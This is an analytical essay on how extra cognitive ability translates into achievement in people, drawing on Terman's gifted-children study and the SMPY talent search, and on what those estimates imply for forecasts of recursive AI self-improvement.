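# What returns to extreme human intelligence imply about recursive AI self-improvement

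## The question, the measures and the feedback loop

Returns to intelligence are the extra achievement that a person or machine gains from a given rise in cognitive ability. Psychologists have studied them in people for about a century, largely by testing children and then seeing what they did as adults. AI forecasters now want the same numbers because AI companies use their systems to help build the next ones. The speed of this process, called recursive self-improvement, depends partly on how much more a better researcher gets done.

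Suppose a company replaced its best AI researcher with someone as far above that person as that person is above the company's median researcher. How much faster would research go? If the company employs a thousand researchers and their skill follows a bell curve, the best is a little over three standard deviations (SDs, the usual unit of spread) above the median, and the replacement would be a little over six. Finding one such person would take a pool of billions of researchers. Evidence about people therefore stops well short of this skill level, and anyone who uses it to answer the question has to extrapolate.

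### What an IQ score measures

An IQ score in effect shows how rare a result is. It does not measure an amount, as a balance measures mass. The publisher gives the test to a sample of people, ranks their raw results, and assigns numbers to the ranks so that the numbers form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points.

| IQ | SDs above average | People at or above this score |
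|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |

These frequencies come from the formula for the bell curve, and the bottom rows are unreliable as descriptions of real people. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard test, took its norms from 2,200 people in 13 age bands, with no more than 200 in a band. By the same formula, only about one in four groups of 200 would include anyone above 145. Ordinary tests also have a ceiling. If one test-taker in a thousand can answer the hardest question, the test cannot separate that person from someone who is one in a million, because both get everything right. To rank very able children, psychologists give them tests meant for people several years older.

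IQ scores stand for ranks, so ratios between them mean nothing. Someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Unlike with Celsius, even the equal spacing of IQ points is a convention. Output, however, has a real zero, and a laboratory that finishes two projects a year does twice as much as one that finishes a single project of the same size. It therefore makes sense to ask by what factor output changes when ability rises by one SD.

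Arguments about machine intelligence run into trouble when they don't specify how intelligence is measured. The philosopher David Chalmers noted in *The Singularity* (2010) that if the case for runaway growth in intelligence succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

### Three curves

Purely for illustration, we can assume that the best of the thousand researchers gets ten times as much done as the median. How much the replacement gets done depends on the shape of the curve of output against ability in SDs.

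Output might rise ever faster with ability. In the simplest version, each SD multiplies output by the same factor, so the replacement does ten times the best researcher's work and a hundred times the median's. *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay in the AI newsletter Second Thoughts, describes a plausible mechanism. A weak programmer may plan twice as many steps as a project needs and take twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. Large projects have many layers of planning, and these factors compound at each one. If output follows such a curve, the gap in output between people at IQ 145 and 130 would be wider than the gap between 130 and 115, and the logarithm of output plotted against ability would be a straight line. A very uneven spread of output would also fit, though luck and early recognition can produce one too.

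Or each additional SD might still help, but by less than the one before. If the gains stayed constant, the replacement would do nineteen times the median's work; if they shrank with each SD, the figure would be between ten and nineteen. Diminishing gains are well documented in computing. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad gives the number of transistors in the best circuits as 3,500 in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and reports that exponential gains in hardware brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. These results concern hardware, so they don't establish the returns to human ability. If human returns diminished in the same way, people with IQs of 145 would outperform those at 130, but by less than those at 130 outperform those at 115. Because there are so few people at the top, such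 a small lead would be hard to distinguish from none.

The remaining possibility is a plateau, a level of ability above which further ability brings little or no further achievement. If the plateau starts below the best researcher, the replacement does ten times the median's work, the same as the departed colleague. The best-known claim of a plateau is the threshold hypothesis, which holds that ability matters for creative achievement only up to a level, often put near IQ 120. If it is right, IQ doesn't predict who will achieve more among people above 120. Work can also produce a plateau whatever the worker's talent. Second Thoughts gives the example of an assembly line, where nobody can work faster than the line moves.

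A plateau is easier to test than returns that rise ever faster or ever more slowly, because a flat stretch stays flat however the ability scale is renumbered, as long as people stay in the same order. A curve that bends upward when ability is measured in SDs can bend downward on another scale. The figures of nineteen and a hundred both depend on measuring ability in SDs.

### Why correlations shrink among the able

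Correlations weaken when one studies only a narrow, selected part of a population, an effect statisticians call range restriction. So the weak correlation between test scores and later success among working scientists, or among students admitted to a selective university, doesn't show that ability stops mattering above the bar for entry, though people often cite it as evidence of such a plateau.

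Suppose ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 in a population (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), and the relation is a straight line with no threshold. Among people above IQ 120, about one in eleven, the SD of ability is about 6 points instead of 15. Other influences on achievement, such as persistence, luck or a good supervisor, vary as much in this group as in the whole population. The correlation within the group is therefore only about 0.23, and the share of the variation in achievement associated with ability falls from 25 per cent to about 5. This happens even though each extra IQ point still adds as much achievement as it does below 120.

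A test for a threshold should therefore measure the slope, meaning how much achievement rises per point of ability. In the imaginary population the slope is the same above and below 120, whereas under the threshold hypothesis it falls to zero above 120. A weak correlation is compatible with both.

Real groups bring further distortions, mostly in the same direction. A test ceiling narrows the range again by giving everyone near the top the same score. Employers also select on several traits at once. If a company hires people whose combined talent and drive exceed some threshold, its less talented staff will tend to be more driven, and talent will look less useful inside the company than it is. Statisticians can correct a restricted correlation with a formula, but the formula assumes that the straight line continues outside the selected group, so it can't be used to test whether the line bends.

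### The feedback loop

The idea that machines might improve themselves explosively goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

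The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". Chalmers called the assumption Good needed the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also described how it could fail. A 10 per cent rise in intelligence might yield a 5 per cent rise in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. On those numbers, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it began.

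Chalmers thought such steep decline unlikely. He argued that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human seems small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing was chosen for his success and differed from the average person in training and circumstances as well as talent. Better evidence would compare people whose ability was measured before they achieved anything.

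*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares recursive self-improvement to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron releases more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it releases fewer. In Yudkowsky's example of a reaction that dies away, engineers build an AI at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, but earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and millions of von Neumanns accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

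Good did not say how the machines would improve. Recent work concentrates on software, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain why in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* New chips take years to design and manufacture, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost as soon as it exists. AI systems do research that yields better algorithms and training methods. These give the company a stronger research workforce on the chips it already has, and that workforce then does more research. They estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs, the computing power of one leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

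Better software can strengthen that workforce by supplying more copies or better ones. An algorithm that halves the computation an AI researcher needs lets the company run twice as many on the same chips, and running each copy faster has much the same effect. Better copies choose more promising experiments and interpret the results more shrewdly, a skill that people in the field call research taste. Returns to intelligence affect the gains from better copies, so a forecast that counts only the number of copies doesn't need to estimate those returns.

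*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates such a loop with invented numbers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each needs only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1, and the number of researchers would become infinite after eight months, though physical limits would intervene long before that. The tipping point is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time. Economists summarise the balance between growing research effort and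 rising difficulty in a single number, the returns to research effort.

The example assumes that all AI researchers are equally good and never improve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that several recent economic models likewise describe a labour explosion in which intelligence stays fixed. These models give a lower bound of sorts, since developers can also spend research effort on raising intelligence and presumably would do some of both. Modelling better copies requires knowing how much more a system achieves per SD of ability and how much research it takes to raise a system by one SD. Studies of people provide no evidence on the second quantity. If output doubled with each SD while the research needed for the next SD tripled, the loop would fizzle just as Forethought's does.

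How much better copies matter depends on how far a developer can get by running more copies of the same model. Several writers think not very far. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more loss and repetition as a developer adds agents to a problem. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that instances of one model share the same training and tend to converge, so a loop of them needs some other source of diversity. Second Thoughts imagines a million Einsteins on one project and expects them to spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for experimental results.

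The same essay uses Einstein as an example of what having more researchers may not achieve. It reports that physicists generally believe someone else would eventually have found special relativity, because the experimental evidence was there. General relativity wasn't needed to explain any pressing puzzle in the observations of the day, and without Einstein it might not have come until much later. The contrast is suggestive, though the mathematician David Hilbert was close behind with the equations in 1915, after hearing Einstein lecture on the problem.

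Estimates of the loop's present strength differ widely. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Less than two months later, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months.

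Systems at that level would be at the top of the human range, and people disagree about whether there is a ceiling there. Some think human genius shows that there is, because people with the very highest scores do not far outperform the merely very able, and great scientists stand out largely because of when they worked, their colleagues and their problem. François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the ARC Prize, made a similar argument in 2017 against any intelligence explosion. Others see no sign of a ceiling. Forethought notes that the human range is wide and that humans are probably just the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper bound. These last arguments concern how intelligent a mind can be, but achievement could level off far below that limit if a smarter mind has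 to wait for the same experiment.

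## Terman's gifted children and the missing Nobel prizes

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, measured the ability of more than a thousand Californian children before any of them had achieved much, and he and his successors followed them for decades. Terman had adapted Alfred Binet's French intelligence test, the first practical one, for American use as the Stanford-Binet. Since about 1850 many doctors and educators had taught that precocious children end up dull or insane. Terman doubted this, and in 1921 he got a grant to find out. A companion study by his student Catharine Cox started with famous historical figures and looked back at their childhoods.

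Terman could not afford to test every pupil, so he relied on teachers to nominate candidates (Terman and Oden, 1947, *The Gifted Child Grows Up*). Each teacher in grades three to eight named the three brightest children in the class, the youngest, and the brightest from the year before. These children took a group test, and those who did well took a short version of the Stanford-Binet and then the full test. Naming the youngest child worked slightly better than naming the brightest, because teachers judged pupils by their schoolwork and made little allowance for age.

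The main search covered about 160,000 pupils and found 661 with an IQ of roughly 140 or more, a level Terman took to be well inside the top 1 per cent. Less systematic searches, tests in high schools and a later round for brothers and sisters raised the total to 1,528, from about 250,000 pupils. To check the search, the team tested every child in three schools and estimated that the nominations had caught close to 90 per cent of those who would have qualified. Terman and Oden reported on the first 25 years, and Terman wrote in a note to a later printing that he planned to follow the group for at least another 25.

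By 1945, when Terman's group averaged about 35 years old, nearly 70 per cent had graduated from college, about ten times the rate for Californians their age. Seventy-three, or about one in twenty, had a PhD or an equivalent doctorate, compared with one or two per thousand in the general population. Among the men, 45 per cent earned $5,000 or more in 1944, compared with 7 per cent of employed American men. The group had published about 90 books and 1,500 articles and held more than 100 patents, though two people held nearly half of them.

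Not all of this is a return to intelligence. Nearly a third of the fathers in the main group worked in the professions, and parents averaged four or five more years of schooling than was usual for their generation. Terman also interfered in the children's lives. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that he wrote a letter on behalf of one boy, Edward Dmytryk, who was soon afterwards living in a good foster home. Dmytryk became a film director and learned of the letter from a reporter seven decades later.

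### The most and least successful men

Comparisons within the group avoid some of these problems. In 1940 Terman, Oden and a colleague reviewed the records of 730 of the men and picked the 150 most and the 150 least successful. They judged success mainly by how far a man had used his intellectual ability, so a badly paid lecturer with a brilliant record could rank high. They left out the women, saying that nobody knew how to rate a housewife's success.

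| | 150 most successful | 150 least successful |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Binet IQ in childhood | 155.0 | 150.0 |
| Terman Group Test IQ in childhood | 143.2 | 142.3 |
| Score on an adult verbal test, 1940 | 112.4 | 94.1 |
| Graduated from college | 90% | 37% |
| PhDs | 33 | 1 |
| Average monthly earnings, 1940 | $387 | $144 |

The two groups had done almost equally well in elementary school but drew apart in high school. Terman and Oden thought that what separated the groups was often "little more than a difference in level of aspiration".

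Extra IQ went with extra success among Terman's men, so a gap of only five IQ points beside a 2.7-fold gap in earnings doesn't show that ability stops mattering somewhere below 150. The men's childhood Stanford-Binet scores had an SD of only about 11 points, which makes the IQ gap about 0.46 SDs. On a bell curve, the average members of the top and bottom fifths for success lie about 2.8 SDs apart in success, so the IQ gap implies a correlation of about 0.17 inside the group. That is weaker than the correlation of a little under 0.4 that a group with this much spread in IQ would show in the imaginary population described earlier, where ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 with no threshold.

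The other two tests are harder to interpret. The near-tie on the Terman Group Test means little because that test had a low ceiling. The gap on the adult test is larger, about 0.6 SDs, but the successful men had far more schooling, which probably raised their scores.

### Shockley, Alvarez and the base rate

No one in Terman's group won a Nobel prize, but two boys his team tested and rejected did. William Shockley shared the 1956 physics prize for the transistor, and Luis Alvarez won the 1968 physics prize for work in particle physics. Since the early 1990s, critics have cited the two men as evidence against the study and against intelligence tests in general. Nautilus' *Your IQ Matters Less Than You Think* reports that Alvarez was tested at about ten, was rejected, and had a PhD by 25.

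Terman had never claimed that his cut-off would pick out geniuses. He and Oden wrote that it was arbitrary and meant only to capture the top 1 per cent. They also knew how rare eminence is. When they went through the names of 348 Americans who had won Rhodes scholarships between 1927 and 1937, they recognised five, two of them only because the men were in the gifted group.

*Genius Revisited Revisited*, an essay on a similar disappointment at a New York school for gifted children, puts the American rate of Nobel prizes in science at perhaps one per million people. At that rate, 1,528 ordinary Americans, a group the size of Terman's, would be expected to include 0.0015 laureates. If Terman's children were fifty times as likely as average to win, which is at the upper end of their advantage in doctorates, the expected number would be 0.08. They would have to be about 650 times as likely for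 it to reach one.

This accounts for the lack of laureates in Terman's group, but not for Shockley and Alvarez, who were in the candidate pool and later won. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated Terman's selection from 168,000 candidates, allowing for the unreliability of the scores and for a link between IQ and winning the prize. They found that he was unlikely to pick a future laureate, mostly because laureates are rare and his cut-off was high. Changes to his method that would have caught Shockley, Alvarez or both were not practical.

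A simpler calculation assumes that exactly two future laureates took the test, that IQ at ten correlates at 0.75 with adult IQ, and that laureates' adult IQs have an SD of 10 points around some average. In the top row, laureates' IQs are distributed like everyone else's. Because the correlation is below 1, adults with very high IQs scored closer to 100, on average, as children, an effect called regression to the mean. Adults who average 145 would have averaged about 134 at ten, which is below Terman's cutoff.

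| Laureates' average adult IQ | Share scoring 140 or more at age ten | Expected laureates in Terman's group | Chance of missing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (IQ irrelevant) | 0.4% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 130 | 8% | 0.2 | 85% |
| 145 | 31% | 0.6 | 48% |
| 160 | 66% | 1.3 | 12% |

If laureates average an IQ of 145, Terman had roughly even odds of missing both future laureates. Missing both is about twice as likely if IQ is irrelevant, so the rejections are weak evidence that it is. They also count against the idea that Nobel-level science requires an IQ of around 160, though two cases are a small sample. According to the essay, Shockley scored about 129, which is 11 points short of the threshold but still in the top 3 per cent.

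The correlation of 0.75 is an assumption, and it would be lower for younger children. The New York school, Hunter College Elementary, selected pupils at kindergarten age, and their average IQ was 157. The essay estimates that they would average about 133 as adults. Of the 210 former pupils who answered a survey in 1988, over 80 per cent had at least a master's degree. The psychologists who ran the survey were disappointed to find nobody who had revolutionised a field, but that result was predictable from these numbers.

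### Early stars and adult stars

Low base rates also affect a much newer and broader claim, that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are largely different people. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) drew this conclusion in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a *Science* review of 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, chess, music and other fields. The share who are different people is nearly 90 per cent for international athletes, about the same for the world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults, and 99 per cent for children in the top 1 per cent on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5 per cent of earners.

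Güllich and colleagues calculate these figures by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. Of athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 18 per cent also do so as seniors, and 28 per cent of international seniors had competed internationally as juniors, so the overlap is about 12 or 13 per cent.

But this measure gives a high percentage "different" almost regardless of how closely the two traits are related. In the earnings comparison, if every child in the top 1 per cent for ability grew up to be in the top 5 per cent of earners, the two groups would still be 80 per cent different, because one is five times the size of the other. If childhood ability made no difference to earnings, they would be 99.2 per cent different. Terman's men were six times as likely as other men to earn $5,000. If they represent the top 1 per cent of men, they and the high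 earners are 94 per cent different by this measure.

The reported 99 per cent is therefore close to what chance would produce. After rounding, it fits anything from a slight disadvantage for the gifted to nearly double the usual likelihood of high pay. It does suggest a weak link between giftedness and early earnings. But the salaries are those of people in their mid-thirties, when many scientists and doctors have only recently finished training. The calculation also combines a sample of 2,329 gifted children with separate records of 3.9 million people.

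A similar problem affects groups of equal size. Suppose performance in youth and in adulthood both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6, a strong correlation for psychology. Then about 19 per cent of the top 1 per cent of young performers would also be in the adult top 1 per cent. The two groups would be 90 per cent different, in the sense that about 90 per cent of the people in at least one group would be in only one. Low base rates could thus produce the headline figure even if early performance substantially predicted adult performance. Güllich and colleagues accept this point. They report that athletes who reach international junior championships have about 49 times the odds of others of reaching the senior ones, and explain that most senior stars still come from the much larger group who never reached the junior championships.

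Their stronger claim is that the very best adults had done worse when young than those just below them. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had a lower citation ranking in their early years than 1,595 nominees who never won. German laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students than winners of the country's highest national science award. The world's top three chess players of the past decade peaked 48 rating points above those ranked fourth to tenth, but had trailed them by 62 at age 14.

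Güllich and colleagues argue that neither restriction of range nor regression to the mean explains this, because neither would turn a positive relation into a negative one. That is correct if the only selection is on adult performance. But nominators may pick scientists for early fame as well as for later work, which would distort the comparison in the same way as hiring on talent and drive combined. This could account for part of the pattern among scientists, though it is a less natural explanation for chess, where the ranking depends only on results. The chess comparison is weak for a different reason, since it includes only 24 players.

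Even if the reversal is real, it concerns early success in a field. A physicist whose first papers attract few citations may have scored very high on an ability test at 12, so the finding does not show that more intelligence stops helping at the highest levels.

### How far into the tail 1,528 people reach

Of the 1,070 children in Terman's group who qualified on the Stanford-Binet, 187 scored 160 or more, whereas a bell curve would put only about eight people in a quarter of a million that high. Keating (1975) concluded that, compared with the curve, the group included too many high scorers and too few low ones. On a bell curve with an SD of 16, IQs above 140 would have an SD of about 5 points, but the group's SD was 10.

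Part of the reason is how the test calculated IQ. At the time, IQ was a child's mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical sixteen-year-old scored 160, however many other ten-year-olds could do the same. After also allowing for regression to the mean, probably fewer than ten people in the group had an adult IQ of 160 on today's scale.

Terman's data include too few people to settle whether someone with an IQ of 160 achieves more than someone with an IQ of 145. The size of the group matters less for more common outcomes such as doctorates. At ordinary rates the group would have earned two or three, and it earned 73. But if one person in 100,000 reaches some level of achievement, and the gifted reach it a hundred times as often, a group this size would contain 1.5 cases on average and none about one time in five. Later talent searches also tested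 children and then waited to see what they achieved, but they gave 12-year-olds a test hard enough to distinguish among the top 1 per cent, and they counted outcomes such as doctorates and patents.

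## Differences within the top one per cent

In 1971 Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which gave college entrance tests to 12- and 13-year-olds. Unlike Terman's tests, these could reliably separate a child at the 99th percentile from one at the 99.99th. More than 5,000 people eventually joined the study. David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow, who have directed it together since 1991, are still following them from Vanderbilt University to see whether that difference mattered, in some cases four decades after the tests.

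### A test meant for older students

To enter the study, a child usually had to score in the top 3 per cent on an ordinary school achievement test. Those who did then took the SAT, a college admissions test in the United States with a mathematics part and a verbal part, each scored from 200 to 800. The SAT is meant for students four or five years older, and few of the children had studied algebra, so they had to work out the mathematics problems from scratch. Lubinski and Benbow report in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (2006) that the children's scores nevertheless spread out in the same way as those of high-school students. A few years later the test could not have told the children apart, because by high school even the weaker members of the study scored close to the maximum.

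| Cohort | Joined | People | Entry requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1972–74 | 2,188 | Maths 390 or verbal 370 by age 13 (top 1 in 100) |
| 2 | 1976–79 | 778 | Maths 500 or verbal 430 (top 1 in 200) |
| 3 | 1980–83 | 501 | Maths 700 or verbal 630 (top 1 in 10,000) |
| 4 | 1992–97 | 1,130 | Top 3% on a school achievement test |
| 5 | 1992 | 714 | New doctoral student at a leading US department of science, mathematics or engineering |

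On a bell curve, the top 1 per cent begins 2.3 SDs above average and the top 1 in 10,000 begins at 3.7. That gap is about as large as the one between an average person and someone at the 92nd percentile. Lubinski and Benbow instead say that the top 1 per cent, with IQs from about 137 to over 200, covers more than a third of the whole IQ range. But hardly anyone gets most of those scores. On a bell curve, only about one person in five billion would have an IQ of 200, so scores that high presumably come from the old mental-age formula.

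The researchers planned to contact members at about 18, 23, 33, 50 and 65. The early rounds were mostly about education. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), for example, followed the third cohort for ten years and compared members who were much better at mathematics than at verbal reasoning, members with the opposite pattern, and members who were about equally good at both. The three groups preferred different courses in high school and college. Later rounds covered patents, papers and tenure.

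### The top and bottom quarters

Jonathan Wai, Lubinski and Benbow published the central comparison in 2005. They ranked 1,975 members of the first two cohorts by mathematics score within each cohort and sex, and compared the top quarter with the bottom quarter more than 20 years after the test. The top quarter had averaged 620 and the bottom quarter 455. They chose outcomes that even gifted people often fail to achieve, including a doctorate, a patent and a tenured post at one of the 50 highest-ranked American universities. The top quarter had significantly more patents, tenured posts, and doctorates in mathematics and science.

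If ability stopped mattering at an IQ of 120, the two quarters should have done equally well, since everyone in both was far above that level. Comparing people within a cohort also avoids the effect of changing times, which could explain differences between cohorts that joined up to a decade apart.

Two later papers by Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow used overlapping groups. The first, in 2007, followed 2,409 members for 25 years and focused on the pattern of their abilities. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) describes significant differences in the careers and creative work of people with different patterns. The second paper, *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008), examines whether the higher scorers in the quartile comparison might do better only because they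 earn better degrees. It sorted 1,586 members by whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. Within each group, the share with at least one patent or scientific paper rose with the mathematics score from age 13.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reviewed this work and split more than 2,300 members into quarters by combined mathematics and verbal score. It concluded that the top quarter had much better prospects than the bottom quarter of earning a doctorate, publishing, securing a patent or reaching the top 5 per cent of incomes. In the general population, only about 1 per cent of adults hold a patent. The review reported these differences as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who achieve it divided by the number who don't, so an odds ratio of 3 means that the top quarter's odds are three times the bottom quarter's.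 For a rare outcome such as a patent, this is nearly the same as three times the rate, but for a common one it overstates the difference in rates.

By about age 50, these people were very productive on average. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later* (2014) reports that 1,650 members of the first two cohorts had together published 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents. About 4 per cent had tenure at a major research university.

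SMPY's directors consider the threshold question settled. In 2005, 79 academic administrators and scientists signed a letter to *Science* arguing that there was little evidence that people at the very top of the range on standardised tests have more successful scientific careers. Lubinski and Benbow replied a year later that their follow-ups had falsified this. SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022), last updated in October 2025, lists five papers from 1992 to 2010 under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". Lubinski (2026), a curriculum vitae from February, lists two papers from 2025, one on members' opinions of their schooling and one on fairness in selection, but apparently no new analysis of the quarters. The case against a threshold therefore rests on work that is at least 16 years old, on people who took the test in the 1970s and early 1980s.

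### One in ten thousand

The third cohort, chosen by a single test at age 12, is the most selective. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compares 380 members of the third cohort, surveyed at an average age of 33, with 586 people from the fifth cohort, who had started doctorates at leading American departments. About 52 per cent of the third cohort had a doctorate (counting medicine and law), compared with 78 per cent of the fifth, which is unsurprising because researchers had recruited the fifth cohort in graduate school. The two groups were about equally likely to hold a tenured or tenure-track post at a top-50 university, and the third cohort had more people with very high incomes.

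In 2016, Matthew Makel and colleagues repeated the study with participants from Duke University's talent search. They traced 259 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 before age 13. Lubinski and Benbow compared the results with those for 320 members of SMPY's third cohort.

| Outcome | Duke (259 people) | SMPY (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% |
| Doctorate from a top-10 university | 16.3% | 22.5% |
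| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 39% | 24% |
| At least one patent | 9% | 15% |

Both groups far exceeded ordinary rates, so the replication succeeded in that sense. But Duke's group was 1.6 times as likely as SMPY's to have published, and SMPY's was 1.7 times as likely as Duke's to hold a patent. The patent gap is a little over two standard errors and might be sampling error, but the publication gap is nearly four standard errors and is very unlikely to be. Among people who met the same cutoff on the same test, then, the rates of publishing and patenting were each more than 50% higher in one talent search's group than in the other's.

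Even figures for the same group can differ. In SMPY's third cohort, 52 per cent had doctorates at age 33, but the table's figure from the follow-up at age 38 is 44 per cent (Vanderbilt University (2014) gives the age and a count of 142 people). Since people don't lose doctorates as they age, the researchers must have counted different members or found out about their degrees in a different way.

### From quarters to a slope

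The quartile comparison can give a rough estimate of how much achievement rises per SD of ability. On a bell curve, people in the top quarter of the top 1 per cent average about 3.1 SDs above the population mean, and people in the bottom quarter average about 2.4, a gap of 0.73 SD. Suppose the top quarter patents at three times the bottom quarter's rate. If every SD multiplies the rate by the same factor, that factor is 3 raised to the power 1/0.73, or about 4.5.

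Small changes to the inputs change this figure a lot. The real quarters are quarters of SMPY's sample, which is not a random slice of the top 1 per cent, because about 30 per cent of the people in the comparison came from the second cohort, which started at 1 in 200. As a check, interpolating SAT scores between SMPY's cut-offs (390, 500 and 700 for the top 1 in 100, 200 and 10,000) puts the two averages of 455 and 620 about 0.79 SD apart, which lowers the factor to 4.0. Using only the stretch from 500 to 700, where 175 points make an SD, the gap is 0.94 SD and the factor is 3.2.

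Regression to the mean, by contrast, raises the estimated effect of ability. If scores at age 12 correlate at 0.75 with adult ability, as assumed earlier for Terman's children, the two quarters differed by only about 0.55 SD as adults. A threefold gap over that distance means a factor of 7.5 per SD of adult ability.

Chance also makes the ratio uncertain. Each quarter of the 1,975 people contains about 494. If 15 people in the bottom quarter and 45 in the top quarter held patents, the ratio would be 3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.7 to 5.3. Given the 0.73 SD gap, that interval is equivalent to a ratio of 2 to 10 per SD.

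Comparing SMPY's cohorts gives actual rates over a wider range of ability, but it mixes differences in ability with differences in date. The figures below combine men and women and count medical and law degrees as doctorates.

| Cohort | People | Average maths score | Doctorate by 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (top 1 in 100) | 1,383 | 524 | 24% |
| 2 (top 1 in 200) | 592 | 552 | 31% |
| 3 (only those with 700 or more in maths) | 293 | 729 | 51% |

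The first and third cohorts are about 1.2 SDs apart, and the third has 2.1 times the rate of doctorates. That is a factor of about 1.9 per SD, or about 2.7 using odds instead of rates. Odds are arguably fairer here, since a rate that starts at 24 per cent can rise only about fourfold before reaching 100 per cent. The third cohort was nearly all men, but comparing only the men gives almost the same factor, about 1.8. The first two cohorts are too close together in ability to measure a slope, so I would not read anything into the apparent steepness between them.

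About 1 per cent of American adults hold a patent, compared with 15 per cent of the 320 people in SMPY's third cohort, who average about 4 SDs above the mean. If the rate rose by a constant factor with each SD, a factor of 2.1 would account for the difference, while a factor of 4.5 would put the third cohort's rate at an impossible 127 per cent.

So a factor of 4.5 could hold only over a short stretch of the ability scale, if it holds at all. The lower factors, around 2, come from wider comparisons and depend less on small counts, though they have their own confounders. Both kinds of evidence count against a plateau anywhere between 2.4 and about 4 SDs, at least for outcomes such as doctorates and patents. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether the slope steepens or flattens in that range.

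### Did the teaching do it?

Nature (2016) reports that Stanley wanted to nurture bright children as well as study them. SMPY arranged for many of its members to skip grades or take fast-paced courses. In the summer programmes, children who scored 500 or more could cover a year of high-school chemistry or mathematics in three weeks, and those who scored 700 or more could cover at least twice as much.

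The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objects that SMPY's researchers intervened with the gifted children they were tracking, so they can't treat what the children later achieved as a pure effect of talent. A reader passes on his objection in a comment on Stewart-Williams' *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, an essay that uses SMPY's results to argue against a threshold. The comment quotes one of the study's papers, *Who Rises to the Top?*, which reports that 95 per cent of participants had taken some form of academic acceleration in high school or earlier.

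He is right that the teaching mattered, and SMPY's own researchers have the best evidence for it. Education Week (2010) covered a study by Wai and colleagues of educational "dose", the amount of advanced courses, enrichment and other opportunities in science and mathematics that a student had before college. Among 1,467 members in the top 0.5 per cent, those with a larger dose had achieved more in science and technology 25 years later. The researchers found a similar pattern among the 714 doctoral students of the fifth cohort. However, students choose much of their own dose and keen students choose more, so keenness may explain part of the pattern.

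*When Less is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) dealt with part of that problem by matching 363 people who had skipped a grade with 657 similar people who had not, all drawn from a group of 3,467 in the top 1 per cent. The grade skippers were more likely to pursue advanced degrees in science and to publish peer-reviewed papers. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as ambition or parental pressure, but the result suggests that acceleration helps.

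This weakens the comparison with the general population, to which Hoel's 95 per cent figure is most directly relevant. The figure describes the 1-in-10,000 group, and some of the difference between its members and ordinary Americans must come from their schooling. They also had unusual families, and about 30 per cent had at least one parent born abroad.

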